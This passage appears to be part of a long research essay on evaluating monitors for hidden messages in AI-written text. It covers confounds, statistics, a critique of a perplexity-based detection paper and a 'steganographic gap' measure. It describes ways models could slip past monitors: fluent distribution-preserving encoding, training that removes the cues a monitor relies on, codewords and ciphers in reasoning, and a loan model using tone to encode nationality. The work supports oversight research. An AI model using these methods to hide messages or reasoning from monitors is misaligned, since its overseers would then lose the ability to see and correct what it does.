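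The monitor therefore probably responds to something besides the awkwardness that the researcher controlled for, but that may still be a form of awkwardness. If the awkward stegotexts read slightly worse than the damaged recipes in a way that surprisal doesn't capture, that alone could produce a difference of a few points.

### When the effects depend on each other

An interaction means that the message has a different effect in awkward text than in fluent text. The estimated interaction here is 6 − 9, or −3 points, with a 95% interval from about −13 to 7, so the data are compatible with no interaction or with a fairly large one. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so the researcher would need 800 texts per group to measure the interaction as precisely as the average effect.

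The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Adding a message raises the flag rate from 5% to 14% for fluent text and from 76% to 82% for awkward text. These increases are similar in percentage points, but the first nearly triples the rate, while the second raises it by only about a twelfth. The monitor already flags awkward text without a message so often that adding one can't raise the rate much. Researchers should report all four rates so that readers can make either comparison.

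A large interaction between fluency and message can make the average effects misleading. Suppose the monitor flags 82% of awkward stegotexts, 10% of awkward covers, and 5% of both fluent stegotexts and fluent covers. The message raises the flag rate by 72 points in awkward text and by zero in fluent text, so the average effect of 36 points describes neither. This could happen if the monitor had learned to recognise the strange words in one poor codebook. For a claim about fluent messages, only the difference between the two fluent groups matters.

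### How often an alarm is right

The confusion has practical consequences for anyone who uses the monitor. Suppose a company checks 100,000 fluent outputs, and one in 1,000 hides a message. In the first invented example, the monitor flags 14% of fluent stegotexts, but someone who had seen only the usual comparison would expect it to flag 82%:

| | With the 14% rate | If 82% were true |
|---|---|---|
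| Messages caught, out of 100 | 14 | 82 |
| False alarms, out of 99,900 covers | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.3% | 1.6% |

Most alarms are false in both cases. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins, and the same problem arises when hidden messages are rare. I would put more weight on the first row, though, because the company would expect to miss 18 messages but would actually miss 86.

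For half its alarms to be right at a 14% detection rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one cover in 7,100. A sample of 200 fluent covers is far too small to confirm such a low rate, because even if the monitor flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 1.5%.

Alarms look much more reliable when a test contains many stegotexts. In the invented experiment, 28 of the 38 fluent texts that the monitor flagged (74%) carried a message. Dimgba and Williams point out a similar problem with their own main test, where three quarters of the texts were stegotexts. Their detector's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.893. Flagging every text would have scored 0.857.

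### AUROC within perplexity bands

A researcher who has only a finished set of stegotexts and covers, and can't make the missing groups, can sort the texts into bands by perplexity and calculate the AUROC within each band. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes this method for medical tests whose results vary with something other than the disease, such as a patient's age.

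For each stegotext, the researcher finds the share of covers in the same band that score lower, and then averages these shares over all the stegotexts. The result is the probability that a stegotext outscores a cover of similar perplexity. Here is an invented example with 200 of each:

| Perplexity | Stegotexts | Covers | AUROC within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 120 | 0.62 |
| Middle | 60 | 60 | 0.58 |
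| High | 120 | 20 | 0.55 |

The average, weighted by the number of stegotexts, is 0.57. If the monitor also scores every text in a higher band above every text in a lower one, the AUROC for all the texts together is 0.84, mostly because the stegotexts are concentrated in the high band.

Pooling can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Even if every band contained stegotexts and covers in the same proportion, a monitor that works well within each band could rank high-perplexity covers above low-perplexity stegotexts. Janes and colleagues show the same effect with simulated data for two medical centres.

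The method assumes that perplexity captures the awkwardness the monitor uses and that each band is narrow, since the stegotexts in a wide band may still be more awkward than the covers. Each band also needs enough texts of both kinds, and in the example the estimate for the high band relies on only 20 covers. The adjusted score describes a monitor with a separate threshold for each band, whereas a monitor with a single threshold would still raise more false alarms on awkward covers.

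### Regression on surface features

A regression can adjust for several surface features at once, such as perplexity, largest surprisal and length, by predicting the monitor's score from them and from whether the text carries a message. The coefficient for the message estimates how much higher the monitor scores a stegotext than a cover with the same features. The estimate is reliable only if the regression has the right mathematical form and stegotexts and covers overlap in these features. If every stegotext is more awkward than every cover, the estimate depends on extrapolation.

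Statistical adjustment also requires good measurements, which is a bigger problem than it sounds. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33, which falsely suggested that sales and deaths were related even apart from the heat. The same false finding appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

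Perplexity under one model is a similarly rough measure of awkwardness. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the false effect that remains after adjustment. Suppose true awkwardness correlates at 0.7 with the presence of a message and at 0.9 with the monitor's score, and the message has no other effect. If measured perplexity correlates at 0.8 with true awkwardness, the adjusted correlation between message and score is still 0.39. If it correlates at 0.95, the adjusted correlation is still 0.16. Testing more texts doesn't remove this false effect and makes it more statistically significant.

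Westfall and Yarkoni also found that a moderately reliable measure could cause more false findings than a very poor one. Zoh and colleagues attribute this result to the assumption that both predictors are equally unreliable. In a monitor test, the researcher knows exactly which texts carry messages, so under their model a better measure of awkwardness always reduces the false effect.

The coefficient's meaning depends on whether awkwardness is a confounder or a mediator. Medical researchers often adjust for confounders, which influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Awkwardness may be a mediator, a result of the encoding that in turn affects detection. The regression is the same for both, as Zoh and colleagues note, but for a mediator the coefficient estimates only the effect that the encoding has by other routes. The monitor may therefore catch a scheme very reliably through its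 awkwardness even if the coefficient is near zero.

### Testing on schemes the monitor has not seen

The researcher can also train the monitor on some encoding schemes and test it on another. Good performance suggests a general ability only if the new scheme doesn't share the old ones' artifacts.

Bai and colleagues found that their Llama detector's performance barely dropped when they trained it on arithmetic coding and tested it on Adaptive Dynamic Grouping, or the reverse. This is weak evidence that the detector can detect steganography in general, because it could have relied on signs of GPT-2's writing in both cases.

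A better choice is a scheme with the opposite effect on fluency. If the monitor trained on awkward stegotexts, the researcher can test it on stegotexts that are smoother than their covers, which Huffman coding can produce. An AUROC well below 0.5 would suggest that the monitor treats awkwardness as the sign of a message. A value well above 0.5 would show that it uses something else, although that could be another artifact shared by both schemes. A value near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the new scheme may leave fewer traces.

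Dimgba and Williams tested their detector on topics absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising topics. But the detector had trained on all three of their encoding schemes, so the test did not measure whether it could detect an unfamiliar one.

### Texts that share a parent

The interval from 2.6 to 12.4 points assumes that the 800 texts are unrelated, but researchers often make several texts from one prompt or several versions of one original text. A monitor that flags one version of an odd recipe is likely to flag the others, so ten versions provide less evidence than ten separate recipes.

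Suppose each group's 200 texts come from 20 prompts, with ten texts per prompt and different prompts for each group. If the monitor's decisions on texts from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 1.9. The interval for the message effect becomes −1.9 to 16.9 points, and the evidence for an effect is no longer convincing. In Miller's analysis of a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

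Using the same parents in all four groups usually makes the comparison more precise. If a particular recipe makes the monitor more likely to flag a text, the flag rate rises both with and without a message, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of this effect.

A bootstrap can account for both situations. The researcher randomly draws as many parents as the original sample had, with replacement, and includes all of a parent's texts each time it is drawn. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, calculates the effect each time, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual texts instead would treat related texts as independent evidence and break up the pairs. Dimgba and Williams resampled whole parents 2,000 times. Janes and colleagues did the same with newborns in a hearing study, which kept the measurements from each child's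 two ears together.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge how much fluency contributed to a monitor's score if the report gives:

- the author of each class of text, with the model, prompts and sampling settings
- the payload in bits per token, the share of messages that decode from the finished text, and the number of texts discarded, with reasons
- the spread of average and largest surprisal in both classes, under a named model, and the score of a classifier that sees only surface features
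- the number of texts flagged and the total in each of the four groups, separately for each scheme, or an explanation of why a group is missing
- how the researchers chose the threshold, and the false-positive rate it gave on new covers
- the number of independent parents, and intervals that keep their texts together
- the share of messages expected in actual use, and the share of alarms that would then be right

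## A published perplexity test, checked step by step

Most of the studies described so far test detectors on particular schemes. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) instead claims that any scheme that hides a payload in a text and preserves its meaning must make the text more complex, and that perplexity can reveal the increase. If that were true, even a perfectly fluent stegotext from a very capable system would contain a trace that a monitor could look for. The paper offers a proof and an experiment with 300 texts, and both have serious problems.

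### Complexity and the Binoculars score

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print "ab" 500 times, but a program that prints 1,000 random letters has to contain the letters, which takes about 4,700 bits. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. No program can compute K(x) for every text, but the size of a compressed file plus its decompression program is an upper limit on it.

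Language models can compress text because a token with a surprisal of 3 bits can be encoded in about 3 bits. Shportko therefore treats perplexity as a rough measure of complexity and proposes one version of it, the Binoculars score, as a detector.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, designed the score to recognise machine-written text. Plain perplexity is unreliable for this because it depends heavily on the prompt, which the detector doesn't see. A passage about a capybara that works as an astrophysicist has a high perplexity even if a machine wrote it. Binoculars corrects for this by using two closely related language models:

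B = average surprisal of the actual tokens / average surprisal expected from the models' predictions.

To compute the denominator, one model supplies the probability of every possible next token and the other supplies each token's surprisal. If both models assign the correct probabilities for the four-token language, the expected surprisal is 1.75 bits, so ordinary sampled text scores 1 on average. Alice's crude stegotext scores 1.867/1.75, or about 1.07, and her prefix-coded stegotext scores 1, like ordinary text.

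A low score suggests a machine author. Hans and colleagues set the threshold at 0.901. Human writing averaged about 1, and GPT-4's capybara passage scored 0.73. Strings of random tokens averaged about 1.35. Shportko instead treats a high score as a sign of a hidden message. Human writing therefore looks more suspicious than ordinary machine output, which would cause false alarms in any channel that carries both.

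### Hiding bits in colours

The experiment used sentences from the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Each text had one to six sentences, and each sentence received a random colour from a list of eight, so each colour encodes three bits. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rewrote each sentence to suggest its colour without naming it. In the published example, the colour is red, and "The project was finally completed after months of effort" becomes "The project was finally completed after months of bloodshed and effort".

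A separate language model then read each sentence and named the colour it suggested. It was right for 95.7% of sentences. After another model had paraphrased the texts, it was right for 54.8%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These are the Binoculars scores:

| Binoculars score | Encoded texts | Paraphrased texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.649 | 1.338 |
| Standard deviation | 1.230 | 0.728 |
| Lowest | 0.443 | 0.380 |
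| Highest | 14.649 | 5.595 |

The score fell after paraphrasing in 63.3% of the pairs. A paired t-test, which compares the average change with its standard error, gave t = 5.11, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Shportko concludes that encoding raised the complexity and paraphrasing lowered it by removing the payload.

### What else could lower the score

The paraphrases are a poor comparison because they still carry much of the message. Shportko estimates that paraphrasing cut the channel's capacity from about 39 to about 14 bits per kilobyte, so more than a third of it remained.

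Paraphrasing also changes Binoculars scores when there is no payload. In an earlier study, *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) put 201 machine-written texts through GPTinf, a commercial paraphraser advertised as able to defeat AI detectors. Binoculars' F1 score dropped from 0.750 on the full test set to 0.553 on a sample that contained these paraphrases. Shportko cites this study as evidence that such paraphrasing raises Binoculars scores, yet paraphrasing lowered them in the colour experiment. The direction seems to depend on the paraphraser and the text, so the 0.310 drop in the colour experiment can't simply be attributed to the lost payload.

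The random colours introduce another problem. An encoder that must fit an arbitrary colour into every sentence will often produce a noun that doesn't belong, such as "bloodshed" in a sentence about finishing a project. A paraphraser that tidies up the sentence is likely to remove the odd noun, and the colour with it. The experiment can't show whether the score fell because the odd noun was removed or because the colour was.

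Binoculars gives little protection against this kind of awkwardness. The denominator at each position depends on the models' predictions, not on the word that came next, so an unexpected noun raises only the numerator there. Suppose a ten-token sentence has an average surprisal of 3 bits and an expected surprisal of 3.2, for a score of 0.94. Adding one noun with a surprisal of 14 bits raises the score to 1.25 if nothing else changes. In a 100-token text with the same averages, the same noun would raise it only to 0.97.

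Binoculars is also unreliable on short texts. Shportko and Verbitsky found that its scores separated human from machine writing better as texts got longer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores rose from 0.037 at 32 tokens to 0.284 at 512. Many texts in the colour experiment must have been closer to 32 tokens than to 512.

This may explain why the scores are so high. The average encoded text scored well above the 1.35 that Hans and colleagues found for random tokens, even though it consisted of readable English sentences. The two papers also describe the score differently. Hans and colleagues take the numerator from Falcon-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, while Shportko takes it from the base model, Falcon-7B. We can therefore learn little about these texts by comparing their scores with published reference values such as the 0.901 threshold.

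### A significant difference but a weak detector

The t-test shows that the average difference is probably real, but not that it is large. Dividing the t-value by the square root of 300, the number of pairs, gives a standardised difference of about 0.3, so the average drop was about 0.3 times the standard deviation of the drops. With that many pairs, a standardised difference of only 0.12 would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

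The two group averages also differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of about 0.59 if the scores followed a bell curve. This is only an approximation, because the scores are far from bell-shaped. One encoded text scored 14.649 and no paraphrase scored above 5.595, so this one text accounts for at least 9% of the average drop.

The 63.3% figure doesn't depend on such extremes, but it is unimpressive. Someone who had both versions of a text and always picked the higher-scoring one as the original stegotext would be wrong more than a third of the time. A real monitor's task is harder because it sees only one version.

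Shportko defines a score for pairs, called Quadroculars, which is the stegotext's Binoculars score minus the cover's. But the experiment reports no scores for the covers, so it never measures Quadroculars. A monitor would also need the original text to use this score in practice.

An earlier test by Shportko, in the 2025 post *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI*, had a better comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote descriptions of nature of about 50 words, some of them with "meet me at midnight" spelled out by the first letters of the words. The encoded texts scored 1.65 on average and the model's ordinary descriptions 0.58, a difference of more than two standard deviations. A difference this large across 34 texts makes it fairly clear that the score can detect this scheme. However, having to start each word with a set letter severely limits word choice, so a text written to spell out random letters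 might score just as high. The test shares its author, score and family of models with the 2026 paper, though that paper calls the result independent evidence.

### Controls that would settle the question

The researcher could separate the possible causes by scoring a few more sets of texts:

| Text | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Original sentences | Whether the stegotexts score higher than their covers at all |
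| Claude's rewrite with no colour instruction | How much rewriting alone changes the score |
| Claude's rewrite with an out-of-place noun that suggests no colour | How much incongruity alone changes the score |
| Claude's rewrite with a colour that suits the sentence | Whether a colour raises the score when it fits |
| Paraphrase of the rewrite with no colour | What the paraphraser does when there is no payload |

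The out-of-place nouns are probably the most informative control. Claude should add nouns about as improbable as the colour nouns to the same sentences. If these texts also average about 1.65, the score is measuring incongruity. A null-payload control would add nothing, because the colours in the experiment were already random.

The last control makes it possible to subtract the paraphraser's own effect. If paraphrasing lowers the scores of the encoded texts by 0.31 and those of the colourless rewrites by 0.30, almost the whole drop comes from the paraphraser. If the colourless rewrites' scores don't change, the drop is related to the colours, although the cause could still be their incongruity.

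The data may already contain some evidence. If the payload raises the score, scores should have dropped less for texts that kept all their colours after paraphrasing than for texts that lost them. Such a difference would only be suggestive, because a paraphrase that keeps the colour has probably also kept the unusual noun.

### The theorem

The objections to the theorem in this part come from working through the proof, not from a published critique. The theorem concerns a cover M₁, a payload P and a stegotext M₂ with a combined length of n bits for the two texts. It states that

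K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n),

where O(log n) is an error that grows no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of n. The theorem has two conditions. A fixed decoder must recover P from M₂, and the two texts must have "identical semantic load", which means that there is some description S from which a short program can print M₁ and another short program can print M₂. "Short" here means that the program's length doesn't grow with the texts.

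The proof's first claim is that both M₁ and P can be recovered from M₂. The decoder recovers P, and a program recovers M₁ by working out the description S from M₂ and then printing M₁ from S. The payload is independent of the cover, so describing both takes about K(M₁) + K(P) bits. The logarithmic error comes from a standard result called symmetry of information, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits to Andrey Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin.

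The definition of semantic load is too loose. S can be any string, including the two texts joined end to end, and a short program can print either text from that. A soup recipe and a weather forecast therefore have identical semantic load. S must also contain the payload, because a program can print M₂ from S and then decode it. This differs from meaning in the ordinary sense, which doesn't determine whether the writer chose "big" or "large", the kind of choice that carries the payload in a synonym scheme.

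The proof also depends on recovering S from M₂. This is inferred from being able to print M₂ from S, but it doesn't follow. For example, a short program can print the first page of a cookbook when given the whole book, but no short program can reconstruct the book from that page.

Assuming that each text reveals S leads to a contradiction. A program could then compute S from the cover, the stegotext from S, and the payload from the stegotext, so the cover would reveal the payload. But the proof also assumes that the cover reveals nothing about the payload. Both can be true only if the payload is so simple that a program of constant length can print it, and then K(P) is absorbed into the error term.

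The theorem can be fixed by assuming only that S can be recovered from the stegotext. It then applies to schemes where the receiver can recover both the exact original text and the payload, since the stegotext must contain the information in both. But most schemes discard the original wording, and a language model that writes from scratch has no original to preserve.

A synonym scheme is a counterexample to the general claim. Suppose a long text has 1,000 places where two words are equally natural, and the original writer chose between them unpredictably. Describing these choices takes about 1,000 bits. Alice then remakes each choice using one bit of a 1,000-bit encrypted payload. The new choices also take about 1,000 bits to describe. Because the payload replaced random information that was already there, the text's complexity stays about the same, whereas the theorem requires it to rise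 by about 1,000 bits.

When a language model writes the text, the random choices made in ordinary sampling add to its complexity just as payload bits do. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) gives the general result that the entropy of a computable distribution equals the average Kolmogorov complexity of its outcomes, within a constant. In the four-token language, 20 sampled tokens contain 35 bits of randomness on average, whether coin tosses or Alice's prefix code selects them. A stegotext may be more complex than one particular cover, such as a string of As, without exceeding ordinary samples in complexity or perplexity. With distribution-preserving encoding, both averages are exactly the same as for ordinary samples.

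Shportko describes the theorem as setting a minimum on how detectable a hidden message can be. This conflicts with work that the paper cites. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for some sources of cover texts, a perfectly secure scheme can carry hidden text at a rate approaching the entropy of the source. No monitor that sees only the texts can beat chance against such a scheme. The paper also relies on *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography* (2009), which proves that, for the most complex sources, a fast and perfectly secure scheme must itself be extremely complex. This complexity makes the encoder hard to build but doesn't make its output easier to detect.

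### From complexity to a score

Even a correct version of the theorem would predict nothing about the colour experiment, because the paper's corollary requires the payload's complexity to be much greater than log n. An original 80-character sentence and its encoded version, also 80 characters, total 1,280 bits at eight bits per character. The base-two logarithm of 1,280 is about 10, while the payload is only 3 bits. For six such pairs, the logarithm is about 13 and the payload is 18 bits, which is still not much greater. The logarithm in the theorem's error term may also be multiplied by a large constant, as Shportko acknowledges.

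The measured drop is also much larger than the payload can explain. Three bits in a 15-token sentence add 0.2 bits per token. If the expected surprisal is about 4 bits per token, roughly the value for the novel excerpts that Hans and colleagues scored, the Binoculars score should rise by about 0.05. The average difference in the experiment was six times that, even though the paraphrases kept part of the payload. Most of the difference probably comes from the awkward way the scheme adds the bits, or from the paraphraser.

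Shportko offers a proof that Quadroculars tracks the difference in Kolmogorov complexity between two texts under three assumptions. One is that the texts have equal length, which does not hold in the "bloodshed and effort" example. Another is that the expected surprisal is nearly the same for both texts.

The strongest assumption is that the language model's average surprisal lies within some small error of the complexity per token, for every possible text. The first 100,000 digits of pi are an exception. A short program can print them, but a language model that hasn't memorised them will assign high surprisal to nearly every digit. For ordinary prose the error may be smaller, though nobody can measure it directly because K is uncomputable. In the 15-token example, the error would have to be below 0.1 bits per token for the payload's predicted effect to exceed the proof's margin of error.

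Shportko acknowledges some of these weaknesses, writing that the definition of semantic load idealises a fuzzy notion and that one family of language models did all the encoding, decoding and paraphrasing. Shportko also lists as an open problem a rigorous link between Binoculars scores and complexity that accounts for the quality of the language model. The proposed next steps include extending the proof to encoders that make random choices and preserve meaning only approximately, a category that already includes Claude's colour rewrites.

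## What this means for fluent messages written by capable AI systems

Suppose a monitor catches 86% of the stegotexts that researchers built for a test. Its success against hidden messages from a capable AI system would depend on whether those messages contain the cue it used. If the cue was clumsy wording, the messages may lack it, because models that write better can usually fit a constraint into natural prose more easily.

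An invented example shows how much this matters. A monitor flags 90% of texts that contain an awkward phrase and 5% of texts that don't, and nothing else influences it. If 95% of the constructed stegotexts contain such a phrase, the monitor flags

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 86%

of them. A more capable system leaves an awkward phrase in only 20% of its messages, so the monitor flags

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 5% = 22%.

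The monitor is the same in both cases and the 86% was measured correctly, but that figure doesn't apply to texts that lack the cue.

Results on existing schemes already suggest that monitors could miss hidden messages in fluent text written by capable AI systems. Dimgba and Williams's detector did very well on next-token encoding but caught only one of 104 synonym stegotexts at its strict threshold. No monitor that reads only the text can beat chance against distribution-preserving encoding.

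Training can also remove a cue. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its output, the model may learn to avoid what the monitor reacts to without changing anything else. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues give a small example of this in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Skaf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve reasoning problems under a filter that banned certain expressions, and it learned to convey the same content with substitutes the filter didn't recognise. A detection score from before such training doesn't reliably predict what the monitor will catch afterwards.

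### Traces that a capable writer may still leave

A capable system's messages may still be detectable. The proofs for distribution-preserving schemes assume that Alice knows the model's exact probabilities and controls the choice of every token. But when a model writes ordinary answers, a separate program draws each token at random from the probabilities the model produces. To send a message, the model has to shift those probabilities towards particular wordings. To keep the message undetectable, it also has to use each wording about as often as it normally would, and it may not be able to estimate those frequencies accurately enough.

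Suppose a text has 200 places where either of two wordings would do, and the model normally chooses the first one 60% of the time. If it uses all 200 choices to encode random message bits, the first wording appears about 100 times instead of 120, and a monitor that counted the right wordings would have an AUROC of about 0.98. If only ten of the choices carry the message, the average count is 119 and the AUROC is about 0.54. A system that can't exactly match its usual wording frequencies therefore becomes easier to detect as it sends more, which is probably the strongest reason to expect some detectable traces. A model that estimated those frequencies more accurately would leave a smaller trace while sending the same number of bits.

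Making a hidden message survive rewording also reduces how much data the text can carry. If a paraphraser flips each hidden bit with a probability of 20%, Alice can send every bit three times and Bob can take the majority. This lowers the error rate to about 10%, but it also cuts the payload rate to a third. With five copies, the error rate falls to about 6% and the payload rate to a fifth.

Alice could instead encode the message in the text's meaning, which a good paraphrase has to preserve. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the two codes that best survived rewriting worked this way, and each summary carried only one bit. That bit was enough to determine a loan decision, so a message can be harmful even at a low payload rate.

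Alice and Bob also need a common code. If they haven't exchanged a key, each has to guess which code the other would choose by default, as *how dangerous is encoded reasoning* explains. Eve can exploit this by posing as one of them and asking the other to choose. If Alice and Bob are language models, she may be able to ask another copy of the model the same question.

There is little evidence on how well models can manage all this. In an experiment described in *NEST*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could not pass secrets by arithmetic coding when asked to, but that result is weak evidence about current systems.

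An October 2026 study tested newer models, but with images. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Bryan Chan and three other researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short phrases in ordinary-looking pictures, without telling it how. In one picture, the height of each star above a lake stands for a letter. Using only screenshots and no shared key, a separate session of Fable recovered 39 of the phrases and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44.

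The models found a common code without arranging one, but a monitor could presumably find it in the same way. However, the decoding sessions included the information that a picture might contain a message, and according to Clubic, someone else had to ask very leading questions before the two models found the phrase in the stars. The researchers had also told the models to hide messages, so the study doesn't show that models do this unprompted. It also doesn't show that they could do it equally well in text.

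### Why oddness is a poor guide

Anwar and colleagues argue that oddness is an unreliable sign of a hidden message, because hidden messages can look normal and odd text can be harmless. Their example of odd text is the strange word choices in a chain of thought from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025. They consider it unclear whether the words were an attempt to encode reasoning or a harmless quirk. A monitor could correctly flag the passage as unusual without determining what the words were for.

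Researchers studying model reasoning also lack texts they know to be free of hidden messages, which they would need as covers. The controls described in earlier sections work because the researcher did the encoding and so knows which texts carry a message. When a model may be hiding its reasoning on its own initiative, nobody knows which texts do. Generating more text from the same model with the same prompt doesn't help, because that text could contain hidden messages too. Another model's reasoning might be free of them, but models reason so differently that a monitor could separate the two by style alone.

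Comparing a suspected model with an earlier version of itself can mislead. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, by Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, studies models that an attacker has fine-tuned to leak secrets through fluent text. It explains that even harmless fine-tuning changes a model's output, which shifts perplexity and KL divergence. It also reports that the shifts from covert training can stay within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

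A shift away from the original model shows only that someone trained it further. A better control than the original is a model that has had a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning on similar data. It serves the same purpose for a whole model as a matched cover does for a message.

Westphal and colleagues propose examining the model's internal activations instead. They trained simple probes on these activations, and probes on the later layers identified the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the covertly trained models than in the original ones. This method doesn't rely on the wording, but it requires access to the model's internals. Tests of these probes also need the harmless fine-tuning control, because further training can change activations as well as text.

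### Measuring who benefits from a text

Anwar and colleagues suggest examining what a text helps its readers do. A hidden message usually serves some purpose, so it should help a receiver who can decode it more than a sentinel, an agent of similar ability who doesn't know the code. They call this difference in benefit the steganographic gap.

To calculate it, the researcher gives both agents the same task, with and without the text, and scores their answers. Let U(X) be an agent's best average score with only the task X, and U(X, Z) its best average score when it also has the text Z. The gain from the text is

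I = U(X, Z) − U(X),

and the steganographic gap is

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel.

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version with a maximum of 1:

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver.

Here is an invented example, with accuracy as the score:

| Agent | Without the text | With the text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

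The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75, so the sentinel can't use three quarters of what the receiver gains from the text. Their scores differ by 40 points when both have the text, but 10 of those points reflect the receiver's greater skill at the task.

The gap should be much less sensitive to awkward wording than a detection score is. For example, a null-payload control reads as badly as a real stegotext, but its random choices carry no useful information for the receiver, so the gap should be about zero. The measure can also work on perfectly fluent text, because the message helps someone who can decode it even if the stegotext has exactly the same distribution as ordinary output.

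A large steganographic gap doesn't require a high payload rate either. The gap depends on how useful the message is for the task, so one decisive bit can produce a large gap, while a long, irrelevant message can produce almost none.

### How the gap behaved in tests

The simplest test by Anwar and colleagues used Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, wrote reasoning for maths problems, multiple-choice questions and a coin-tracking task. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel saw a version with some words in Rot13. When the sentinel was the same model as the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were encoded to 1 when all were.

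The zero was guaranteed because at that point two copies of the same model were reading the same text. The receiver also never had to decode anything. The test therefore confirms that the measure responds to how much the sentinel can read, but it only simulates hidden reasoning.

In the next test, the models wrote the codewords themselves. The task was to work out which way up a coin ends after a series of flips. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another had two codewords for each side, "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A third had none.

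| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Receiver's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, East, Moon, West | None | 52 points | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 50 points | 0.70 |
| Sun, East, Moon, West | Sun, Moon | 52 points | 0.29 |

In the last row, the sentinel gained 37 points from the reasoning, so the gap is 52 − 37 = 15 points and the normalised value is 15/52 = 0.29. The last two rows have the same number of unfamiliar codewords, but the gap is much smaller in the last one, probably because that sentinel already had half the code.

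A sentinel can also work out a code. When Anwar and colleagues made the sentinels reason for longer about the Sun and Moon texts, the gap shrank and the sentinels more often stated what the codewords meant. The gap therefore depends on the text, the task and the pair of agents, and it can disappear with a better sentinel.

A more realistic test used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, trained on 2,000 to 6,000 examples to write its reasoning in a cipher. The model wrote programs with a hidden backdoor, and the test measured how well each agent could recover the backdoor's secret trigger from the reasoning. The gap between agents grew as the model trained on the cipher. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Related models may be better at decoding each other's ciphers, but Anwar and colleagues also suggest that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may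 have made it less helpful. If so, part of the gap came from refusals rather than an inability to decode.

### When the code is open to everyone

Anwar and colleagues also tried a code that any good reader can understand. They trained a model to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, using a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. In their biased data, nationality determined the correct loan decision. The sentinel was the same model before this training.

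With the summaries, both agents predicted about 88% of the decisions correctly. The sentinel had started from a lower score, so it gained about twice as much as the receiver, and the normalised gap was −1.00. When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, neither agent gained anything, and the reported gap was 0.00, although the normalised formula is undefined here because it divides zero by zero. Neither task showed a positive gap, so by this definition the tone is not a hidden code.

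That is a reasonable result, but something can still be wrong when the gap is zero. The model still used tone to let nationality decide who got a loan, and an overseer who checked only for explicit mentions of nationality would miss it. Training had also taught the model to vary its summaries by nationality, yet neither agent could name the nationality from them. A zero gap may mean that both agents can read the information or that neither can.

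An open code can also become private with more training. Anwar and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the loan experiment, by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), the model first used tone, then switched after much longer training to a code that gave it an advantage over an untrained auditor.

### What the gap requires

The auditor must be able to intercept the text and show it to both agents in a setting where their actions have no real consequences. This is usually possible for written reasoning. The message must also have a measurable effect during the test. An instruction to behave normally now and do something harmful next month will go undetected.

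The choice of task matters for the same reason. Rot13 changes letters but not digits, so in a test on maths problems the numbers remained readable and the gap for predicting the answers stayed near zero. Anwar and colleagues had also inserted sentences in which the model appeared to say it was being evaluated. The gap for finding those sentences rose sharply as more words were encoded. An auditor who tested only the maths answers would have concluded that the text contained nothing hidden.

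Finding a comparable sentinel may be the hardest requirement. When the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct served as the sentinel in the Rot13 test, some gaps were negative at light levels of encoding because the weak model had more to gain from readable reasoning than the strong one. This difference could mask a hidden message. A poorly matched sentinel can also cause a false alarm. If it reads only English, it will gain nothing from a French text, and the gap will be positive even though nobody hid anything. Trying several sentinels of different abilities helps, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a hidden code.

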